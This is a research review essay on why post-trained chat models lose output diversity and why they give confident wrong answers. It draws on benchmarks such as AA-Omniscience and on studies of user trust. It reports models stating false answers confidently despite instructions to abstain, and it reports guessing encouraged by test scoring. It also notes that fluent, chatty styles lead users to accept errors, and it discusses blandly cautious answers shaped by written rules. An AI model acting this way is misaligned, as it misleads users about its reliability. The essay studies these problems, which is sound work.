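In four other collections of preferences, five base models assigned the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of these collections, so replacing human raters with AI raters may not remove the bias. This comparison is weaker evidence, however, because it does not hold quality constant, and better answers may simply be more probable.

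Even in the main test, equally correct answers can differ in quality. Clear writing is probably both more helpful and more predictable, and if so, α partly measures quality.

The ratings support the direction of the effect, but its size is even harder to determine. The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas the test used the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, the average is 1/200 of the total, so an α of 0.57 in the test corresponds to about 0.003 in the derivation. If β is 0.1, γ is then about 1.03, which would hardly change anything. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula with the same β would give a γ of 6.7. If β is 0.001, the converted α gives a γ of about 3.9, which is worse than in the joke example.

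Zhang and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, which would mean training one model on the original ratings and another on the same ratings corrected for typicality, then comparing the models' answers. If they are right, collecting more ratings of the same kind will not make answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly would reproduce their bias.

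### A training objective that favours one peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that raters have any bias. They start from the same objective, with the same reward and penalty, and compare two answers at its optimum:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

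A small difference in reward has a large effect because it is divided by β, which is often small, and the result is used as an exponent. With a reward difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-reward answer becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as one that was equally probable under the base model.

In the three-joke example, the base model told the third joke only 20% of the time. If the reward model gives the first two jokes 1.0 and the third 1.1, the probabilities become 37%, 22% and 40% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the third joke's probability rises above 99.9%. So a difference in score that no reader would notice can make a model tell the same joke almost every time.

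If all three jokes get exactly the same reward, the last term is zero and the probabilities stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. The two accounts differ on ties. Zhang and colleagues think that raters break them in favour of the familiar answer. In GX-Chen and colleagues' account, ties preserve the base model's proportions, which may already be very lopsided. When rewards differ, the highest-scoring answer wins, whether or not it is familiar. Typicality bias is a special case of this, in which the gap in reward is α times the difference in log-probability. But Zhang and colleagues' account suggests correcting the ratings, while GX-Chen and colleagues' account suggests changing the objective.

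The similarity between rival companies' models is some evidence for typicality. If base models learn from much the same text, raising their probabilities to a power pushes them all towards the same answer, whereas accidental differences in reward should push different companies' models towards different answers. Nearly all the models choose the oak when asked to name a tree, which looks more like the effect of typicality. But the companies may also use similar raters and example answers, which could produce the same agreement.

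GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account on a simple task. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either a 1 or a 2, and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model had preferred. The formula predicts less collapse than this, because equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The training process probably contributes, since an answer that happens to come up more often early on also gets rewarded more often.

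Their remedy gives extra reward to good answers that the base model rarely produces. With it, many runs produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. The benefit was less clear when they trained another small model on real chat prompts. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the average number of distinct answers from 4.01 to between 3.88 and 3.96, well within the margin of error. The remedy raised the average to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the version, but did not make the answers more diverse in meaning, as measured by embeddings.

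*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slightly different explanation, in which maximising the average reward causes the collapse and the penalty for moving away from the base model only limits it. Its remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a rare success counts for more than a common one.

The claim "designed to collapse" also applies only in particular settings. The formula allows several peaks when β is large enough. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, limits the claim in its abstract to "common settings" such as a weak penalty. Whether real chat models lose variety this way depends on what happens at each stage of their training.

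### Which stage of training does the damage?

The suspicion that RLHF causes mode collapse began around the time of the first ChatGPT, when a researcher who writes as janus noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept choosing 97 when asked for a random number, and speculated about a connection with RLHF. OpenAI later revealed that it had fine-tuned this model on highly rated examples instead of using RLHF.

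*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, then tried the prompt on text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, and found no fixation on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently the most varied. The post suggested that the KL penalty may have kept the RLHF model close to its base model, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

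The author acknowledged that the evidence was thin. A commenter objected that the newer model was plainly worse at poetry, and that none of its poems were usable because they all sounded like greetings cards. The post had measured only how unpredictable the next token was, but a set of stories can vary in every sentence and still all end with a wedding party. The author agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure and said they had never meant to deny that it was real. A later study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, separated these two kinds of variety and found that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently.

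The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the training data and saved a copy of the model after each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion weights, on 15 tasks that included summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and diversity was one minus the average cosine similarity between its answers.

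Three lines of training started from the same base model. In the Think line, the model first imitated about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The Instruct line had the same three kinds of training but drew its examples from more sources and left out the reasoning. The RL-Zero line used only reinforcement learning. The table gives each change as a share of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

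| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

In both full lines, the largest loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. DPO reduced variety much more in the Instruct line than in the Think line, probably because the Think model had little left to lose. The effects also depended on the task. On a set of school maths problems, DPO made the Instruct model's answers more varied, but reinforcement learning then removed 37% of the base model's variety.

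The Instruct figure reflects both a loss of variety and a partial recovery. The Instruct line started from the Think model after its supervised stage, rather than from the base model, and most of the variety had already gone by then. Training on the broader set of examples brought back a median of 40% of what the model had lost. Imitating examples can therefore make a model's answers more varied as well as less. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports the same for other models and data. Some models start out too uniform and others too varied, and fine-tuning can move either kind towards the variety of the target text.

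Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the data, and advise developers who want variety to use more than one or two teacher models. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two lines differ in their starting points and kind of examples as well as the number of teachers.

RL-Zero is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning must collapse a model's diversity. It had no KL penalty, which is the most dangerous setting according to the formulas above, yet the models kept 93% of the base model's diversity. One likely reason is that most of the rewards were for checkable tasks such as maths and code, which put little pressure on how the models wrote stories. The kind of reward also mattered, since models rewarded for working code kept 88% of the diversity and a model rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. But RL-Zero is a poor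 recipe for developers to copy, because its versions solved only 50% to 61% of the school maths problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. It also provides little evidence about typicality bias, since checking a sum does not involve a rater's taste.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar order of events when they measured the diversity of poems at each training stage of a 70-billion-weight model from Tulu-3, another open family. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. More than half of the variety was lost before the model was trained on any preference data, so typicality bias in that data cannot have caused this part of the loss. DPO then nearly halved what was left, which fits their account better.

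The bias might still have influenced the supervised stage indirectly. Both Olmo lines learned from the answers of existing chat models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through post-training themselves. If those models gave a narrow range of answers, for whatever reason, a model trained to imitate them would do the same.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

A base model often gets things wrong, and wrong answers differ from one another more than right ones do. Some diversity is therefore lost because the chat model makes fewer errors. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. If diversity still falls among those, the model's range of correct answers has narrowed too.

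| Task | Share of the loss due to removing wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | more than 90% |
| Writing short programs (MBPP) | 62% |
| Maths | 36% to 43% |
| Following instructions about format (IFEval) | 17% |

Much of the collapse is therefore an improvement for programs, although the embeddings may miss differences in how two pieces of code work. For formatting instructions, which can be followed in many ways, most of the collapse is a real loss of variety.

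The loss of variety has a practical drawback even when the answers are correct. A common way to improve accuracy is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. On the school maths problems, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already much more accurate, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical, so voting could correct few of its errors. On TruthfulQA, voting made all the models less accurate because their most frequent answer was often the misconception.

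The trade-off is starkest for stories, which have no correct answer. When the base model wrote 16 stories for a prompt, the effective number of different stories was 6.9. (For longer texts, this measure counts two similar stories as less than two.) For Think and Instruct, it was about 2.6. The stories' vocabulary became more varied over the same training, even as the stories themselves became more alike. Yet these formulaic stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, and its stories won about half the time.

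This helps to explain why developers tolerate mode collapse. A user who reads one story gets a better one, and would have to read several to notice that they are alike. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged these comparisons, and Karouzos and colleagues treat its judgments as supplementary. It may favour typical stories, which would exaggerate the margin. But a win rate of 97% is hard to attribute to that bias alone, and base models often ramble or lose track of the story.

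### Trained-in views and written rules

Many chat answers seem deliberately bland. They hedge, avoid taking sides and recommend professional advice. Developers write rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and a demand for neutral, cautious answers may produce this style. No published experiment appears to have tested this by training the same base model with and without such rules.

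The closest evidence comes from training models towards one side of a disagreement. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had one answer for each side of one of six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side in turn, then asked them new questions without saying which side to take.

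The models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions after supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the training data. This carried over to work and family life, which the training had left out, and to answers in the models' own words. Dierking and colleagues found similar effects in the models they trained with RLHF or DPO, and they call the result default collapse.

More training also made models less likely to give the opposing view when asked. A model trained towards individualism might still choose the individualist option when told to answer as a collectivist. In most of these cases, it also failed the simpler task of identifying the collectivist option. A little training on that simpler task raised accuracy on both tasks from near zero to over 90%, while leaving the model's default answers mostly unchanged. Some of the recovery may only reflect the similar wording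 of the two tasks.

If a rule favouring neutral answers works like this, a modest amount of training on it could affect answers on topics the rule wasn't written for and make the model harder to talk out of its caution. This is an extrapolation, though, because neutrality isn't one side of a cultural disagreement, and Dierking and colleagues say their one-sided training isn't meant to represent the mix of aims that commercial models are trained on.

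Parikh's one-word answers are a small hint that something besides typicality affects what the models say. Most people named the United States when asked for a country, but the models almost never did. If the base models answer anything like people, raising their probabilities to a power would have made that answer more common. Some part of training, possibly a rule, the raters or the example answers, seems to have steered the models away from the obvious choice.

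### Does asking for several answers bring the variety back?

Training could make answers more alike by erasing the less typical ones, or by leaving them in place but making the model very unlikely to choose them. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a method that helps to tell these possibilities apart. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. The most typical reply is then a list of different jokes instead of the single most typical joke.

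On poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests, with larger gains in larger models. On the Tulu model after DPO, direct requests for poems kept only 23.8% of the base model's diversity, while Verbalized Sampling brought this up to 66.8%. Most of the variety was therefore still in the weights. This does not show that typicality bias was what suppressed it, because the method should work just as well if the cause was the supervised examples or the training objective.

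The probabilities may not be the important part, either. Zhang and colleagues also tried simply asking for a list.

| Diversity score | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The plain list gave about 60% to 90% of the improvement. Human readers noticed more of a difference between the two methods, at least for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated stories requested one at a time 2.74, stories from a plain list 2.76 and stories from Verbalized Sampling 3.06. Other researchers found no advantage with GPT-4o. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it named 92.8% of the possible answers within 100 answers when asked for all of them, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities helped a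 small Llama model slightly.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows that asking for a list sharply changes a model's answers. Asked for one flip of a fair coin at a time, GPT-4o gave the same side about 95% of the time. Asked for two flips in one reply, it gave heads and tails equally often overall. When it chose numbers from 1 to 5, the results evened out only when it gave five in one reply. The lists look balanced because the model's earlier answers are in the context and it avoids repeating them. The answers still aren't random, since a real coin would land the same way twice in half of all pairs.

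Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", without further training. They base this on an experiment in which they made the Think models answer without reasoning first. On most tasks the answers became less accurate but no more varied, which shows that reasoning first is not what makes them alike. The experiment does not rule out other changes to the prompt, and one of these, Verbalized Sampling, does make answers more varied.

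Their own experiment has exceptions. When the final Think model answered without reasoning, the diversity of its summaries of online posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Diversity also rose on two sets of news summaries. Much of this extra variety may be worthless, because summary quality fell badly on at least one of the news sets.

The newest methods recover more variety than Verbalized Sampling does, partly because they don't rely on the model to make random choices. In *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model asked to write a story about a dog first lists the decisions that will shape it, such as the setting and the dog's role. For each decision it lists several options, and an ordinary random number generator picks one. Later options depend on earlier picks, so if the story is set in ancient Rome, they may include gladiators. The model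 then writes the story to fit all the choices.

Geng and colleagues collected 256 answers from Claude Opus 4.8 to each of a set of open-ended chat requests, then scored the diversity of those at least about as good as its usual answers. Their method scored 7.1 times as high as direct requests. About 55 of its answers covered as wide a range as 256 from plain lists, the next best method. Plain lists, in turn, often did better than Verbalized Sampling. The gains grew as models became better at following instructions, even though those models' direct answers tended to become less varied. A well-trained chat model can evidently produce a wide range of good answers if something outside it makes the choices.

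None of this changes how a chat model responds to an ordinary request for one wedding toast. Karouzos and colleagues are right in the sense that the preference for the typical answer is in the weights. Prompting also fails to recover some of the variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put some of the base model's original layers back into chat models, and the altered models gave more varied answers than the unaltered ones even when both used Verbalized Sampling.

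## How often are chat models confidently wrong, and can readers tell?

To count confident errors fairly, a test must use questions with known answers and let the model decline to answer. Many tests count only right answers, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, deducts marks for wrong answers, and its public leaderboard covers the newest models.

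### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics from business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then reworded or dropped the ambiguous ones. The team also tried them on leading models to make sure the questions were hard enough.

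The answers are short and exact. In one question, the model must give the higher heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is "24.8", so "28.0" is wrong, while "25" counts as partially correct because it is accurate but less precise than the question requires. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a reliable source, that counts as an abstention.

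Models answer from memory, without web search or documents. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched human grades better than those of the other models they tried.

Three figures come out of this. If a model gives *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers and abstains *a* times, then

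$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. A rate of 80% means that, of the questions the model failed to get right, it answered 80% falsely and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. It does not mean that 80% of all the model's answers are false.

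The current leader is Claude Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Since the index is right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, the model must have given 79 − 67 = 12 wrong answers per hundred. The other 9 were abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

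The model with the best score is wrong on about one hard question in eight. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a false answer more than half the time, despite the instruction to abstain.

### A low rate can go with many errors

The number of wrong answers depends on two things, how often the model falls short of a right answer and what it does then:

$$\text{wrong answers per 100} = \text{hallucination rate} \times (100 - \text{accuracy in \%})$$

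Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly. Of the other 84 questions in every hundred, it answered about 22 wrongly. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is more than twice as high, but it gives about half as many wrong answers because it answers all but 21 questions in every hundred correctly. The two models took different versions of the test. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably favours Haiku.

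Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they give at most 4 wrong answers per hundred questions. Third place on the index, also held by a version of Fable 5.2, is a score of 64. A model with a 4% rate would beat that score if it got more than about 65 questions per hundred right. The two Gemini models must therefore give a partial answer or none to at least a third of the questions, compared with 9 per hundred for Fable 5.2.

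Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose one of the Gemini models gets 50 questions right and 2 wrong. Fable 5.2 would then give 29 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice for someone who can check each answer in a few seconds. Gemini is better if one wrong answer does more harm than three right ones do good, as perhaps for a pharmacist looking up a dose.

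The index penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. That weighting is a choice, and Artificial Analysis uses a different one in its overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. Under that rule, a Gemini 4 model with an accuracy above about 52% would beat Fable 5.2, and a model that abstained from every question would get a third of the available marks.

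The same useless model would get 0 on the index. As Jackson and colleagues point out, that would have put it fourth of the 36 models tested in November 2025. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions. But very small models often have low hallucination rates even though they know little. LFM3-1.7B comes just behind the two Gemini models, at 8%, and on the older questions MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of all, 1%.

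### A year of change

The table converts the published figures into results per hundred questions. The 2026 set has 3,000 questions and is the harder one.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | about 0 |
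| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2025 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 2026 | at most 65 | 1 to 4 | at least 33 | 4% | at most 64 |

When the test appeared, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. The rest gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. General ability predicted reliability poorly. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that trailed the leaders on most tests, did well on this one, while some strong newer models did badly.

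The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place despite a hallucination rate of 88%. To beat an index of 4.8 with that rate, a model must get at least 49% of the questions right. Gemini 3 Pro won by knowing more answers, but it rarely declined to answer when it didn't know.

That rate has fallen to 4% in Google's newest models in about a year. The change in the question set can't account for a difference of this size, so developers can evidently train away a strong tendency to answer without knowing. It is less clear how many right answers the models now miss because they are more cautious.

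Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, seems to make fewer errors than Fable 5.1 mainly because it gets more questions right. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43 on the older questions, which works out at 24 wrong answers per hundred. Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers on harder questions, yet both models gave a partial answer or none to about 9 questions per hundred.

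The questions in any public test may have been in the models' training data. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, scores on the two groups correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models have memorised the public questions.

These numbers don't measure how often answers in ordinary chats are false. The questions are meant for experts, and a chat product can often search the web, so everyday answers should be more accurate. But few users ask the model to answer only when it is confident, and without that instruction it may well guess more.

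### Does a model's confidence track its accuracy?

Because of that instruction, each answer in AA-Omniscience counts as a confident one. Excluding partial answers, about 44% of GPT-5's answers and 42% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's were correct, so a reader who trusted either model's answers would have been misled more often than not. The share of correct answers was about 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus, 74% for Fable 5.1 and 87% for Fable 5.2.

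An answer from the best model is therefore much better evidence than it was a year ago. That could be true even if the model is no better at distinguishing the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of all the questions right, so its answers would usually be right even if it chose at random which questions to answer.

Measuring that ability would require making the model answer the questions it had declined, and AA-Omniscience does not collect such answers. If Haiku would have got nearly all of its 62 declined or partly answered questions wrong, it chose well which ones to answer. If it would have got 42% of them right, the same rate as on the questions it did answer, its choices were no better than chance.

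Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but Grok gave about ten fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and instead abstained or answered partially. Holding back more often seems to have prevented errors without losing correct answers. This is only a hint, because the two models may know different things.

Jackson and colleagues describe the test as a measure of calibration, but the models only answer or abstain and never give a probability. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that is 60% sure from one that is 99% sure. It also doesn't check whether answers containing words such as "probably" or "I believe" are wrong more often, so a model could do well on the index and still word its least certain answer in the same way as its most certain one.

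### Everyday questions

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested leading chatbots on questions closer to ordinary use. Full Fact's staff asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency (including whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

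Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots repeatedly failed to say when an answer was in doubt. They sometimes presented an outdated figure or policy as current. Several also gave one country's rules as if they applied across the UK, when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

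Readers will find errors like these hard to catch, because the answer was once true, or is true somewhere, and it omits the date or place that would have prompted them to check. AA-Omniscience can't measure these errors either, because each of its questions has a single right answer.

Full Fact's title refers to answers that changed from one day to the next. Its summary is more restrained, reporting clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. Some variation is normal because models sample their answers. But a user normally asks once and sees either Sunday's answer or Monday's, with nothing in the wording to tell them apart. The study is good at detecting such changes because it repeated its questions daily, but 22 questions are a weak basis for estimating how often chatbots are wrong in general.

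Other studies of everyday topics give much higher figures, though they count more than false statements. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) describes a test of five chatbots on health questions, in which evaluators flagged about half of the answers as problematic. Grok did worst (58%), followed by ChatGPT (52%) and Meta AI (50%). The headline somewhat overstates the result, since a problematic answer need not be false. Evaluators rated 32% of answers to open-ended questions "highly problematic", compared with 7% of answers to closed ones. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, where online advice conflicts and good evidence is scarcer.

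The chatbots refused to answer only 2 of the 250 questions, which suggests that they rarely held back when nobody had told them to. But a chatbot can express doubt without refusing, and a flat refusal would often be unhelpful to someone with a health worry. The study came out in May 2026, so its chatbots are older than the models that now lead AA-Omniscience.

In a 2025 study of news answers, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. VRT's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* reports that 31% of answers had missing or misleading references and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. The 20% figure is the closer match for confident error. Gemini did worst by a wide margin, with significant issues in 76% of its answers.

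Chatbots do better with some falsehoods that are already in circulation. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, wrote queries around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed falsehoods on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results fared worse. Full Fact's finding about sensitive questions is consistent with the chatbots' results. One possible reason is that well-known falsehoods attract published rebuttals, while an outdated benefit rate does not.

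### What readers notice

Much of the evidence suggests that a pleasant or fluent style makes confident errors harder for readers to spot.

In a study by communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated a chatbot that gave incorrect information eloquently as highly as one that gave correct answers curtly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

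Readers could have noticed the errors and still produced that result. If they rate a curt, wrong chatbot 3 out of 7, and add one point for correct answers and another for fluent wording, then the fluent, wrong chatbot and the curt, correct one tie at 4, even though readers have marked down the errors. The tie does show that a rating is a poor guide to accuracy when style varies too, which matters for preference training as well as for readers.

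US researchers Maggie Liao (University of Georgia) and S. Shyam Sundar (Penn State) found a similar effect with conversational style. People were more likely to trust misinformation from a chattier chatbot, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong", according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Their explanation is that people usually start with some distrust of machines, which they expect to lack human intuition and judgement, and that conversation weakens this distrust. Sundar adds that a reply to a user's specific question seems tailored to them, which no earlier technology could manage without a script.

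A confident answer can also make people surer of themselves. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, which the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus covered in *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* ("Wrong AI advice made people three times less accurate"). Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Those who had advice from an AI system were right a third as often as those without it, and felt more than twice as sure of their answers.

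Accuracy fell partly because of the study's design, since the advice was regularly wrong and following it was bound to lower the score. The rise in confidence is more informative. Most people asked about a football shirt in an old film know that they don't remember it. Once someone supplies an answer, they seem less aware of this, which weakens their best reason to look the answer up. Film trivia may exaggerate the effect, since people have little knowledge to check the advice against and lose little by accepting it.

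Liao and Sundar gave users a verification website and found that such tools can make them more sceptical. But in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people continued to rely on a chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked and others never did, depending on their own characteristics. A warm tone didn't explain who checked, but it made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

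The two findings are compatible, because a tool can work well but help only the people who open it. If that explains both findings, a "check this answer" button would mostly help users who were already careful.

Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this may only mean that careful people consult more sources. A second chatbot is a useful check only when it makes different mistakes from the first, and it may not always do so, because rival companies' models are similar.

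## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues, three of the four at OpenAI, give the best-known answer in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that a pre-trained model makes errors wherever its probabilities cannot separate true statements from false ones, even if all its training text was true. Post-training should teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But most tests score that reply zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

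"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first gives the example of a birthday, that of Adam Kalai, one of its authors. He and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chat model, for the date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Errors left by pre-training

If a base model's training text never mentioned a certain person's birthday, the best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, because the pre-training penalty, −ln *p*, favours probabilities that reflect the model's uncertainty. These probabilities are reasonable, but the software then draws one date, and the resulting sentence states it as flatly as it would state Einstein's birthday. That sentence will be false 364 times out of 365. The model would avoid this if it gave "I don't know" a high probability, but people seldom write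 that about birthdays, so pre-training would penalise the model for doing so.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing two tasks. One is to generate text. The other is to judge whether a given text is valid, when half of the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any base model can do the second task with its own probabilities. It accepts a text if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The inequality is

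$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's generated texts that are false, err$_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of texts it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is a calibration error, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their true total probability.

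The proof starts by doubling err$_{\text{judge}}$, which gives the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of valid text that it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability is at least their share of all errors. The model puts the same total probability on rejected texts as the training distribution does, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of this is on valid texts, because each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is on rejected errors.

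In the birthday example, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is therefore mistaken only about the right date, which makes its misjudgement rate 1/2. Because it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is very close to the true rate of 364/365.

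The result assumes that the training text contains no errors. This makes it stronger, because real training text contains many errors that models can also learn. The result also requires δ to be small. If a model gave the accepted texts too much probability overall, scaling down all their probabilities would lower its training penalty, and pre-training tends to find such easy improvements. Requiring a small δ is much weaker than requiring full calibration, because δ concerns a single threshold.

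A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The inequality allows this, because such a model has a δ close to 1. The mathematics therefore doesn't imply that a chat model must make things up after post-training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, lists "hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception. It adds that a small model may find it easier to recognise its limits, because a model with no Māori can reply "I don't know" to a question in the language without having to estimate, as a model with some Māori must, how reliable its answer would be.

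By this argument, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays have no pattern behind them. This prediction uses an old estimate by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of birthdays that appear once is an estimate of how often a question will concern someone whose birthday never appeared. The model may well remember the birthdays that appeared once, but it has to guess the ones that never did.

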